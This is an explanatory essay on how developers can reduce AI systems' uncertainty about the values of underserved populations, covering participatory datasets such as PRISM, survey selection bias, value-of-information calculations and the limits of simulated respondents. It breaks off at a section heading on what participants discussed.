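# Reducing AI systems' uncertainty about the values of underserved populations: participatory data and regional models

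## What an AI system does not know about an underserved population

Value uncertainty is an AI system's lack of knowledge about what the people it serves want or consider right. A chat assistant constantly needs this knowledge, for example to decide whether to answer a question about a family quarrel bluntly or gently, or whether to treat a religious duty as a reason for acting or as background. Developers have a great deal of evidence about the values of some populations and very little about those of others. An underserved population is one that supplied little training data or feedback relative to its size, and that AI systems serve less well as a result.

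Developers can make the system cautious where it knows little, so that it hedges, lists several views or declines to answer, or they can try to find out more. Many of those who try to find out more use participatory data, which people knowingly contribute about their own language, norms or preferences, with some say over its content. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of model responses from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, members of the American public proposed rules for a model and voted on them. Volunteers in the Aya project wrote example requests and answers in their own languages. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia. How much either approach helps depends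 on what kind of ignorance the system starts with.

### How a language model comes by its assumptions

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, begins to acquire its assumptions about users in pre-training, when developers feed it a very large body of text and it adjusts its internal weights until it predicts the next word of a passage well. The model learns what Kenyans or Norwegians want from patterns in this text, such as who asks, who answers and what passes for a sensible reply, rather than from a list that someone enters. A view that appears on a million web pages therefore shapes far more predictions than one that appears on a thousand, and a view that people hold but seldom publish shapes hardly any.

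Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web. Its site lists training sets that Google, Meta, Hugging Face and others derived from it. The organisation acknowledges that English is overrepresented and in December 2024 began working with speakers of other languages to correct this. The work is unfinished, and *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) still lists support for overlooked languages among the foundation's main efforts.

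Estimates of the imbalance between languages on the web vary a lot with the method of counting. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish, in second place, on 6.0%. OBDILCI (2025), which studies languages on the internet, puts English at only about 20% of web content and Chinese at 19%, with a margin of plus or minus 20% on its figures. Even by OBDILCI's count, English has 1.42 times the content that its share of the world's speakers would predict and Hindi has 0.66 times, so Hindi has less than half as much content per speaker as English.

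After pre-training, developers use instruction data, which pairs requests with suitable responses, to teach the model to follow requests. The people who write these pairs decide what counts as suitable, including how long an answer should be, how polite it should be, and when it needs a disclaimer. Developers then use preference data, which consists of people's ratings or comparisons of model responses. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers collect comparisons, fit a second model (the reward model) that predicts the pooled judgments as one score, and train the language model to score highly. The training therefore depends on whose judgments were pooled, and Kirk and colleagues point out that many earlier datasets drew on small or biased samples from crowdwork platforms and technology circles.

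Models simulate survey answers more accurately for people in wealthier and more technologically advanced countries, according to *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prompted models with the demographic profiles of 2,420 groups in 59 countries. For each question, they compared the spread of the model's answers with the spread among real respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. Preference training did not systematically improve average accuracy or make accuracy more even across countries, so it should not be relied on to make up for what earlier training lacked.

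*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found a similar pattern on a narrower subject. The predictions were accurate overall, but errors shrank as national income and internet access rose. The relationship was strongest for Google's Gemini, whose errors had moderate correlations of −0.52 with income and −0.49 with internet access. Income accounts for about 27% of the variation in Gemini's errors between countries, so it is only a rough guide to who is underserved.

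When a model lacks data about a population, it fills the gap from the populations it has data on. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier evaluation of five GPT models, all now several generations old, against nationally representative surveys. The values in the models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever cultural context the prompt specified.

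### Three parts of value uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put both at fifty-fifty. They could look up the word, which means head, but no reference would tell them how the coin will land.

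Some uncertainty about a population's values can be reduced by learning more, just as uncertainty about the meaning of a Swahili word can. For example, a developer who does not know what share of a population wants frank medical news could find out. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes reducing this kind of uncertainty in a language model by adding more informative examples to the training data or suitable examples to the prompt. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that, for a fixed problem and a well-chosen type of model, the learner's ignorance about the best predictor shrinks as observations accumulate and disappears in the limit.

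A population's values change over the years, so data about them goes out of date and the reducible part of the uncertainty increases again. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a similar problem with a coin that somebody swaps for another between tosses. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared real shifts in national survey answers with the shifts that models predicted. On the importance of religion, Llama-3.3-70B underestimated the change in the United States, predicted no change in Australia although there had been one, and predicted a change in the wrong direction for India. When a question carried no date, the models' answers defaulted to an older survey year on more than half of the items.

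Even if a system knew exactly how opinion in a population was divided, it could still misjudge an individual. If 70% of people want frank news and 30% do not, a system that assumes the next person wants it has a 30% chance of being wrong. *Hidden Consensus* draws on research holding that disagreement among raters, long dismissed as measurement error, can reflect ambiguous wording, different readings or real differences in values. A system can at least describe such disagreement. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) trains a model with a reward that rises as its stated confidence gets closer to the split among human annotators, so the model should express low confidence on a question that divides people evenly.

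Whether disagreement is irreducible depends on what information the system can use. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two overlapping groups of data points that no rule can separate using one measured feature. Adding a second feature separates them cleanly, but makes the fitting problem harder and requires more data. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) states more generally that reducibility "depends heavily on what is defined as knowledge". Differences among a country's people look like chance when a system knows only the user's country, but become learnable if it can ask the user. The boundary between reducible uncertainty and disagreement therefore depends on the level of description, which here is the population.

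A question also may not measure the value it is meant to measure. Kirk and colleagues surveyed participants about how much they cared about qualities such as factuality. After the participants had real conversations with models, they rated how the response they chose had performed on the same qualities and why they had preferred it. The survey answers correlated only weakly with these later ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have interfered. More respondents would make both sets of results more precise, but a developer still wouldn't know which to train on. Interviews can also leave values unclear. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026) examines how experts coded the values expressed in ethnographic interviews. It treats high disagreement among the experts as a possible sign that some values in the material are ambiguous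 or hard to infer.

Health economists, who have to decide on thin evidence which treatments to fund, make nearly the same distinctions. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between not knowing a quantity's true value, known differences between identifiable kinds of patient, and errors that arise because the model misrepresents reality. It does not count the differences between patients as uncertainty about the truth. *PD144 Uncertainty In Precision Medicine* (Rothery, Alarid Escudero and colleagues, 2025) also separates uncertainty, heterogeneity and bias before estimating the value of further research.

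A system's own confidence is a poor way to tell these apart. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the cases in which a model's repeated answers varied least. Even in these cases, different models disagreed more when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so a model can be consistently wrong. Comparing models helps, but probably less for underserved populations than elsewhere, since models trained on overlapping web text may share a gap and give the same wrong answer.

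### What learning is worth

The value of information is the gain from learning something before choosing. Suppose an assistant must decide how to answer users from one population. A direct answer is worth +1 to a user who wants directness and −1 to one who does not. A cautious answer is worth 0 to everyone. The share of users who want directness is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3, and the developer does not know which.

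If a share *p* of users want direct answers, answering everyone directly yields *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, per user. That is 0.6 when the share is 0.8 and −0.4 when it is 0.3. These average 0.1, slightly more than the 0 from caution, so with no data the best policy is to answer everyone directly. A developer who learns the share first can answer directly when it is 0.8 and cautiously when it is 0.3, which yields 0.6 half of the time and 0 the other half, an average of 0.3. If the system has data on each person's preference, it can give direct answers only to those who want them and avoid every −1. This yields 0.8 or 0.3, an average of 0.55.

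| What the system knows | Best policy | Average gain per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only that the share is 0.8 or 0.3 | Direct answers for everyone | 0.1 |
| The population's share | Direct answers at 0.8, cautious ones at 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Each user's wish | Direct answers for those who want them | 0.55 |

The step from 0.1 to 0.3 is the value of removing all reducible uncertainty about the population. Decision theorists call it the expected value of perfect information, and Espinoza, Manca and colleagues (2014), in *The Value of Heterogeneity for Cost-Effectiveness Subgroup Analysis*, write it as

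$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta} \max_{j} NB(j,\theta) - \max_{j} \mathbb{E}_{\theta} NB(j,\theta)$$

where *j* is the option, θ the unknown quantity (here the share) and *NB* the net benefit. The first term lets the chooser see θ and then pick. In the second the chooser has to pick first. The result is a ceiling on what research can be worth, because no real study removes all uncertainty.

Real studies can get close to the ceiling with few participants, at least in a case this simple. Suppose the developer asks one person, picked at random, whether they want direct answers, then answers everyone directly if that person says yes and cautiously if not. The average gain rises from 0.1 to 0.18. If the developer asks ten people and answers everyone directly when six or more want it, the average gain reaches 0.28. Fenwick and colleagues call the improvement from a study of a given size the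 expected value of sample information, and what is left after the study's costs the expected net benefit of sampling. A study is worth running when its expected net benefit is positive.

The example also shows why the kind of uncertainty matters. Before any data, the chance that the next user wants directness is 0.55, halfway between 0.8 and 0.3. If the developer knew for certain that the share in another population was 0.55, the prediction for the next user and the best policy would be the same, but a survey of that population would be worth nothing. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same observation about coins. Complete ignorance of a coin's bias, averaged over all the possibilities, gives the same probability of heads as certain knowledge that the coin is fair, one half. A system that stores only "55% likely" therefore loses the information its developer needs to decide whether a survey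 would be useful.

The variance of a yes-or-no wish with probability 0.55 is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Of this, 0.0625 comes from not knowing which share is the true one, and 0.185 comes from differences among people within the population. A perfect survey therefore removes about a quarter of the uncertainty about the next user, but it provides 0.2 of the 0.45 gain that would come from complete knowledge of every user.

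The other 0.25 requires knowledge of individuals, and in real decisions that can be by far the larger part. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, studied treatment choices for 65-year-old prostate cancer patients in the United States. Finding the treatment that is best on average was worth about 0.7 million dollars a year, while finding the best one for each patient, given his own preferences, was worth about 70 million. Almost all of that value vanished when insurance shielded patients from differences in cost, so the result is fragile. But the reason behind it is general. People attach different priorities to the same outcomes and differ in their attitudes to risk, as Ioannidis and Garber (2011) observe in *Individualized Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*.

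Subgroups lie between the whole population and the single person. Espinoza and colleagues distinguish the value of dividing existing evidence by subgroup from the value of collecting more evidence on each subgroup. In their study of heart patients, each further subdivision added less than the one before. A developer who has ratings from a country but has never broken them down by region or religion may therefore gain something at little expense by doing so before running a new survey.

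These figures are per user, so the total depends on how many people benefit and for how long. In a worked example by Fenwick and colleagues, a gain of two units of health per patient, for 100 patients a year over five years, is worth about 47 million dollars. They warn that such totals are very sensitive to the number of years assumed, which is especially relevant to values that change over time. Part of a study's cost is fixed, while its benefit grows with the number of users, so a developer who ranks studies by net benefit alone will keep choosing large populations over small ones. Estimating the benefit from current user numbers makes this worse, because people have less reason to use a system that serves them badly.

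### When caution is the better choice

In the example, caution is never the better default without data, because an unwanted direct answer is assumed to do exactly as much harm as a wanted one does good. If the harm is 3 instead of 1, direct answers for everyone lose 0.8 per user on average, and caution becomes the better default. Learning the share of users who want direct answers still helps, but only by 0.1. Once the harm exceeds 4, direct answers for everyone lose even when 80% of users want them, so a survey of the population is worth nothing because no result could change the policy. Fenwick and colleagues state the general rule that information has value only where it may alter a decision, however uncertain the quantity is. Knowing each user's own wish still yields an average of 0.55 per user at any level of harm.

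Some errors also persist after the decision that caused them. Fenwick and colleagues note that harmful medical practices are hard to eliminate once doctors have adopted them, and that sunk costs may justify offering a new treatment only to patients enrolled in a study until the results arrive. A developer could likewise try direct answers on a sensitive subject only with people who agreed to the trial. In machine learning, a "reject option" lets a classifier decline to decide, and active learning lets a system seek out the data that would reduce its uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention both as reasons to distinguish between kinds of uncertainty.

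Surveys take time and money too. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 each. This small sum excludes design, recruitment and analysis, and they could recruit from an existing online workforce that spoke English. The fixed costs will be higher for populations that lack such a platform or speak a language few researchers know.

One might worry less about the expense of biased data in surveys generally than about the false confidence it creates, but the example shows something stronger.

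Suppose that everyone who responds belongs to a group in which 80% want directness, regardless of what the rest of the population wants. A survey of any size then gives an estimate of 0.8. If the harm is 3, the developer switches from cautious to direct answers, expecting a gain of 0.2 per user, but loses 0.8 per user on average. Without the survey, the system would have stayed cautious and lost nothing.

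A system that always hedges collects little evidence about what people want, which is an argument against caution. In the example, a cautious answer is worth 0 to every user, so the system can't learn anything about the share from their reactions. Actual users do complain or rephrase, but those who give up and leave provide no ratings. Hedging also places the greatest burden on the populations developers know least about. If the true share is 0.8, each of those users forgoes 0.6 on average, and the system gathers no evidence that would let it stop hedging. But acting boldly can also stall learning. Fenwick and colleagues warn that adopting a treatment on immature evidence weakens the incentive to do further research.

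A developer can be cautious with most users while learning from a few. In the example, suppose the harm stays at 3 and the system gives direct answers to ten randomly chosen users, to see how they react, while hedging with everyone else. The trial causes a total loss of 8 units on average. If the developer then switches to directness only when seven or more of the ten wanted it, each later user gains about 0.08 units, and these gains make up for the loss after a little over a hundred users. But the ten trial users bear the whole loss, which is a good reason to ask people what they want before testing direct answers on them.

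## Whose answers can stand for a population

In the example above, a developer who asked ten people what they wanted did almost as well as one who knew what the whole population wanted. That only works if the developer picks the ten at random, and projects that gather participatory data can rarely do this. Their participants are the people who hear about the project, can use its website and have an hour to spare. If those people want different things from everyone else, recruiting more of them does not correct the estimate.

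### How selection produces error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer across the whole population, *f* is the share of the population that took part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, however people came to be in it, as long as they answer truthfully.

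Suppose 1,000 of a language's 10 million speakers answer a yes-or-no question on which the speakers split evenly. Then *f* is 0.0001, the square root is about 100 and σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 100 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points, so measured support is 75% when true support is 50%. A random sample of four people would typically miss by as much. The effective sample size is therefore about four, which is the number of independent, randomly chosen respondents who would provide as much information as the survey. The usual margin of error, which accounts only for random sampling error, would be less than three points either side of 75%.

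In this example, a correlation as small as 0.005 means strong selection, because people who would say yes are three times as likely to take part as people who would say no. The correlation can't exceed about 0.01, its value if only people who would say yes took part. Selection this strong is easy to imagine if the question concerns frank talk about religion and the participants are mostly young graduates in cities.

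Suppose the developer recruits 100,000 people the same way, and people who would answer yes are still three times as likely to join. The result is still 75% and the effective sample size is still four, but the margin of error has shrunk to 0.3 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the correlation had stayed at 0.005, the actual error would have fallen to 2.5 points.

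Statisticians disagree about which quantity to treat as stable. Meng's "law of large populations" holds the correlation fixed, so the error, relative to that of a random sample of the same size, grows with the square root of the population size. According to notes on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, Roderick Little objected to this in *The "Law of Large Populations" Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift* (2023) and preferred to write the bias as (1 − *f*) times the gap between participants' and non-participants' average answers. Both formulas give 25 points in the example. Which quantity one would expect to carry over from one survey to another depends on how each survey recruits.

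Researchers can't calculate ρ from a dataset alone, because everyone in it took part. They also need the true figure from another source, which they had for COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with official records of first doses. The two largest surveys were the furthest off. In April 2021 the Facebook survey, with about 250,000 responses a week, had an effective sample size below 10. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

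In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on the Facebook survey's data from India. The 25,000 weekly responses were about as informative as responses from two randomly chosen people. The correlation was 0.004 in a sample of roughly one adult in 50,000, so the 0.005 in the example is plausible.

| Survey | Recruitment | Responses | Overestimate of first doses |
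| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi–Facebook, US | Facebook news feed | 250,000 a week | 17 points (May 2021) |
| Census Household Pulse, US | Texts and emails to listed households | 75,000 a wave | 14 points (May 2021) |
| Axios–Ipsos, US | Panel recruited from a random sample of addresses | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points (May 2021) |
| Facebook survey, India | Facebook | 25,000 a week | 37 points (average, May to September 2021) |
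| CVoter, India | Telephone | 2,700 a week | 14 points (average, May to September 2021) |

Results like these are not unusual. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a vaccination benchmark and found a median error of 9.8 points. Of those surveys, 29 deviated from the benchmark by more than chance would explain.

The problem is worse for values, since there is no official count of, for example, how many people want blunt medical advice. For such cases, Meng suggests borrowing plausible correlations from similar surveys and seeing how much the conclusion changes. Developers can also ask questions that are less affected by selection. Yang and colleagues found larger effective sample sizes for changes over time and for the gap between women and men than for the overall vaccination rate, presumably because a bias that affects both sides of a comparison partly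 cancels. But comparisons can still be unreliable. In March 2021, the American Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed only weakly with the official one (a rank correlation of 0.31), although the correlation rose to 0.78 by May.

### When a few people supply most of the answers

The number of answers in a dataset can also be far larger than the number of people behind them. Suppose five speakers of a language each rate 200 model responses. That makes 1,000 ratings, but someone who likes short answers will prefer them over and over, so the later ratings add little. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

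$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

where *n* is the total number of answers, *m* the number per person and *r* the correlation between two answers from the same person. With *r* at 0.5, the 1,000 ratings carry the information of 1,000 / 100.5, or about ten independent answers. If the five went on rating forever, the figure would never exceed ten. The same 1,000 ratings from 200 people giving five each would be worth about 333.

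The harm from relying on a few contributors depends on the question. Speakers mostly agree on whether a sentence is grammatical, so *r* is low and five careful raters may be enough. On questions of value, people differ consistently from one another, so *r* is likely to be high. When a few volunteers write most of a language's data, as happened for some languages in Aya, the data can therefore teach a model good grammar but only a handful of people's opinions.

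Ten is also optimistic, because the formula assumes that the five raters were drawn at random. If they are all friends of the project's coordinator, selection bias adds further error.

### Who has no chance of taking part

Some selection happens before anyone decides whether to volunteer. In 2021, about 40% of Indian adults actively used Facebook, compared with 87% of Americans, and 76% of the Indian users were men. The Indian survey respondents were even less typical. Yang and colleagues report that 84% were men, 74% had at least a college education (compared with 13% of Indian adults), and 73% lived in cities (compared with 31%). A dataset gathered this way would include many Indian participants but very few rural women.

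Crowdwork platforms, which pay registered workers to do small online tasks, narrow the pool further. PRISM recruited through one, as did Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) for *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. Wang and colleagues studied how AI systems misrepresent marginalised groups, but could include only groups with enough members on the platform Prolific. They note that training data is also unlikely to represent people who have never been online, or cultures that prize oral tradition over writing.

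Language and literacy also exclude people. Most of these tasks ask participants to read long passages and type replies, so a fluent speaker who writes only in a second language, or does not write at all, can't contribute. Some projects also want participants who already know something about AI, because newcomers may find the questions confusing. Collective Constitutional AI screened for familiarity with AI.

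Each filter is reasonable on its own, but together they can exclude nearly everyone. If half of a population is online, half of those people read the survey's language comfortably, and one in five of that group has used a chatbot, then only 5% of the population can take part. A larger sample drawn with the same filters would still exclude the other 95%.

It is also hard to know in advance which groups will be missing. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research? (2026)*, researchers asked a language model to predict from published disaster research which groups a survey after Hurricane Milton in Florida would underrepresent. Its ranking barely matched the actual gaps (a rank correlation of 0.12). People reporting a disability made up 29.1% of respondents, twice their share of the population, and nothing in the literature had suggested this. A project therefore has to compare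 its participants with the population rather than rely on a list of groups that are usually missing.

### Quotas, weights and local recruitment

The simplest remedy is a quota, a fixed number of places for each group. A survey of India might reserve 690 of every 1,000 places for rural residents, who are 69% of adults. This guarantees the right proportions, but it assumes that the rural people who join think like those who don't. That assumption fails if recruiters fill the places with the people who are easiest to find.

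Weighting answers after they are collected relies on the same assumption. In the Indian Facebook survey, 27% of respondents were rural, so to match the population each rural response would have to count about 2.6 times and each urban one about 0.4 times. Adjusting a sample to known population totals is called poststratification. It makes the result less precise because a few heavily weighted people can sway it. Even if the assumption holds, 1,000 responses weighted this unevenly give only about as much precision as 530 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't make up for a group having no respondents.

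The vaccine surveys show how often the assumption fails. The American Facebook survey did not weight by education, so its weighted results underrepresented people without a degree by nearly 20 points. The Census Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. CVoter's weighted sample in India closely matched the census on age, gender, education and rurality, but its estimates were off by 14 points on average, and its effective sample size was nine. Within each demographic group, the people who answered must have differed from those who did not. So a dataset whose participants match a country's census may still misrepresent that country's values.

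Multilevel regression with poststratification is a more elaborate method for groups with few respondents. The analyst divides the population into small cells, such as women over 60 with little schooling in one province. A statistical model then estimates the average answer in each cell, pulling the estimates for cells with few respondents towards those of similar cells. Finally, the analyst averages the estimates, weighting each cell by its census population.

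This works well with sparse data when similar-looking groups hold similar views. Suppose four people from a minority all say yes, while comparable cells average 50%, and the model gives those cells as much influence as 16 further respondents. Its estimate for the minority is (4 × 100% + 16 × 50%) / 20, or 60%. That correction is sensible if the four respondents were unrepresentative, but if the minority really is unanimous, the estimate is 40 points too low because it mostly reflects other groups' views. The method also needs up-to-date population counts for every cell, which are often missing where they are most needed. CVoter's weights, for example, relied partly on a 2011 census.

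Of these remedies, only local recruitment can reach people the filters exclude. Interviewers can visit households, speak the local language and record spoken answers. Ipsos, which ran the most accurate American survey, gave internet access and tablets to panel members who had neither, and Bradley and colleagues suggest that careful collection contributed more to the survey's accuracy than later adjustment did. But local recruitment assumes that recruiters don't favor some people over others. A project that enters a village through its headman or a charity may meet only the people those contacts know. People may also give a visitor the polite answer instead of the true one.

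In-person interviews cost more each, but they can give a more accurate estimate for the same money. At PRISM's rate of about £10.50 each, 1,000 online participants cost £10,500. If a household interview costs ten times as much, the same money buys 100. A random sample of 100 is typically off by about five percentage points, compared with 25 for the self-selected sample of 1,000 in the example. Refusals will make real interviews less accurate than this, as happened with CVoter's telephone interviews, but the error would have to be about five times as large to match that of the larger survey.

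### Simulated respondents

Some researchers and companies now survey language models instead of recruiting people. They give a model a description, such as a 45-year-old married woman in Mexico with a secondary education, and record how it answers a survey question. Thousands of such answers cost very little, which makes the method tempting for populations that surveys hardly reach.

Simulated respondents can look accurate on average. In a test against a Chilean survey, *Emulating Public Opinion (2025)* found that they reproduced broad patterns and trends with no strong sign of demographic bias, although the test did not cover education or social class. The paper also warns of larger errors for underrepresented groups. *Synthetic social data (2025)* reports an earlier study in which ChatGPT simulated Western, English-speaking and developed countries better than others. Jian and colleagues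 found much the same with other models.

A model's good average score may reveal little about how well it represents a population. In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) compared eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with World Values Survey answers from five countries. They divided respondents into several hundred groups by country, age, education and other traits. The models' median accuracy for individual groups was 0.83 out of 1, but assigning the overall average to every group did as well or better in 157 of 164 tests. The models' median score for matching the pattern of similarities and differences between groups was 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match.

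*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a similar test of four models on values in 63 countries. All four were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at predicting individual answers than simple statistical predictions from real survey data. The models also relied far too heavily on identity. Americans' political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in their real confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in simulated answers. The more capable models did no better on this, and often did worse.

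Wang and colleagues give two reasons why such stereotyping is likely. Text that mentions a group by name often comes from outsiders, and training rewards a model for producing the most probable words, which favours one typical answer over the range of real ones. Wang and colleagues compared free-text answers from 3,200 people with answers that four models from 2023 gave in the role of members of 16 American identity groups. The simulated answers were less varied than the human ones on nearly every measure. GPT-4's answer about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision focused on not being able to see pictures of the border. Its answers for this group and for non-binary people were closer to outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote. Increasing the randomness of the output helped little, because GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they became as varied as people's.

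Chen and colleagues found that models inflated the gaps between groups two to four times, whereas da Silva and colleagues found gaps that were too small in 43 of 52 tests of unmodified models. The studies used different questions and divided people differently, which may explain the disagreement. In either case, simulation is an unreliable way to find out how an underserved group differs from its neighbours, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

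A more basic objection is that a model simulates a population from the same text whose gaps made the system uncertain. Running it 10,000 times narrows the margin of error around the model's existing estimate but adds no information about the people. As with the biased survey in the earlier example, collecting more responses does not remove the bias.

Wang and colleagues still accept simulation for pilot studies, where it can expose a confusing question before anyone pays for interviews. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth? (2025)* offers a way to limit overconfidence in simulated answers. It uses the discrepancy between simulated and human answers to estimate how many human respondents the model is equivalent to for a type of question. But the estimate requires human answers, so it can't justify relying on simulation alone for a population with no human data.

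### Countries and languages as stand-ins for communities

Even a perfect random sample represents only the population it was drawn from, and projects usually define that population by country or language because both are easy to record. Neither matches a community well. Some twenty countries share Spanish, and India's citizens speak hundreds of languages. A migrant may share a language with one group and daily life with another.

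Pooling of this kind is easy to miss. When Da Silva and colleagues set out to test CultureLLM, a method that trains models on survey answers to represent particular cultures, they found that its "Spanish" training set combined respondents from Mexico and Argentina. They rebuilt the set with only Mexican respondents. Training on the new set brought the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average, but did not make the models better at representing how Mexicans differ from one another.

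The earlier example shows how pooling communities in a survey can harm one of them. Suppose two communities of equal size share a language, and 80% of the first want direct answers but only 30% of the second do. A flawless survey of the language's speakers finds that 55% want direct answers, so the developer gives them to everyone, and the second community loses 0.4 per user on average. Separate surveys would have led the developer to give the second community cautious answers, avoiding that loss. Surveying more people would not reveal the mistake, because 55% is correct for the speakers as a whole, even though it describes neither community.

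Dividing people more finely has limits too. Political leaning is only weakly linked to confidence in banks, which suggests that a single label can predict little about a person. A developer who treats every label as decisive will repeat the models' stereotyping. Developers could reasonably record several characteristics, let participants describe their own community, and split the results only where the answers really differ.

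Each group that a population is split into needs its own respondents. The precision of a random sample depends on how many people are in it and hardly at all on the size of the population, so a community of 50,000 needs about as many respondents as one of 50 million. In either case, a sample of about 100 people has a typical error of five percentage points. PRISM's 1,500 participants, spread evenly over 75 countries, would come to 20 per country. Even if they had been chosen at random, the typical error for a country would be about 11 points, and it would be larger for a region or religious group within that country.

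## Preference ratings from individuals in many countries

A developer can break ratings down by community only if each rating comes with information about the person who gave it. Many early preference datasets were small and included little of this information. In one well-known dataset, 28 people living in the United States supplied more than 80% of the feedback, according to a comparison by Kirk and colleagues. They designed PRISM to link each participant's background with their stated preferences for AI systems and their ratings of actual responses.

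### How PRISM collected its ratings

In November and December 2023, 1,500 workers on the crowdwork platform Prolific filled in a survey. They reported how familiar they were with language models and used sliders to rate how much they agreed that a model should be factual, safe, creative and so on. They also wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary model how to behave, and a short description of their own values. They described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no ready-made list fits every country.

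Participants largely agreed on the importance of factuality and helpfulness, which both averaged about 89 out of 100. The statement that a model should reflect "my values or cultural perspectives" averaged only 54, with answers spread widely on both sides (standard deviation 26). So a developer who matches a model to a population's values will please some people in that population and do something others did not ask for.

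Of the 1,500 people, 1,396 went on to talk to models. They were to have six conversations, two of each of three types. In unguided conversations, they could raise any topic. In values-guided conversations, they chose a topic that was important to them, and in controversy-guided conversations, they chose one on which people in their community or country would disagree.

Each conversation worked as follows:

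1. The participant picked a type and wrote an opening message.
2. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, replied to it.
3. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that one score would not anchor the next.
4. The model with the highest score continued the conversation and offered two replies at every further turn, which the participant also rated.
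5. At the end, the participant rated the winning first reply on the qualities from the survey, rated how much each quality had mattered to the choice, and described what an ideal conversation would have looked like.

This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

Unlike a simple choice, a slider records how strongly someone prefers one reply to another. But people use sliders differently, and two people with the same opinion of a reply may score it 60 and 90. PRISM allows a rough check of this. In 40 cases, different participants happened to send the same message and receive the same reply, and their highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. In 44 cases, one participant received the same reply from two or more models at once, and these scores differed by only 6 points on average. The 6-point figure probably understates how imprecisely people score, since anyone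 who sees identical replies together will try to score them alike. Even so, imprecise scoring alone is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap.

Differences in values can't explain all of the variation in scores either. Three people said "Hello", got the same polite greeting back, and gave it 24, 100 and 1. They probably had different ideas of what a good score was, or of how interesting a greeting should be. Three others asked whether God exists and gave a model's answer of "yes" scores of 71, 17 and 17. That looks like a difference in values, but we can't be sure from the scores alone.

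### Who took part

PRISM's 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. The United States and the United Kingdom account for 630 of them, partly because the researchers recruited a sample in each country that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Another 23 countries contributed only one person each.

Kirk and colleagues set quotas to give the world's regions similar numbers, but the platform did not have the people to fill them. They required workers to be fluent in English and to live in the country where they were born. All 6,584 African workers who met these conditions lived in South Africa. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born there and 19 in Nigeria. Of the 50 born in the Middle East, 47 were born in Israel. Sixty participants were born in Asia, but only 18 lived there, 11 in Japan and 7 in South Korea. Nine were born in India and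 none lived there. (Some participants' details on the platform were out of date, which is how people living abroad got in.)

Participants also had to use a laptop or desktop computer because the site did not work on phones, which excluded anyone who could only get online with a phone. About 99% of the text is in English, 65% of participants described themselves as white, and 59% had a university degree. PRISM covers more of the world than earlier datasets, but it includes almost nobody from most underserved populations, and only emigrants from some of the largest.

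Because PRISM records who each rater is, other researchers can try to correct the skew. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) adapts sortition, the selection of citizens' panels by lot, to make the group of raters behind a model more representative. It compares the result with training on all raters. Like weighting, this method can't make up for groups with no raters.

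### What people chose to talk about

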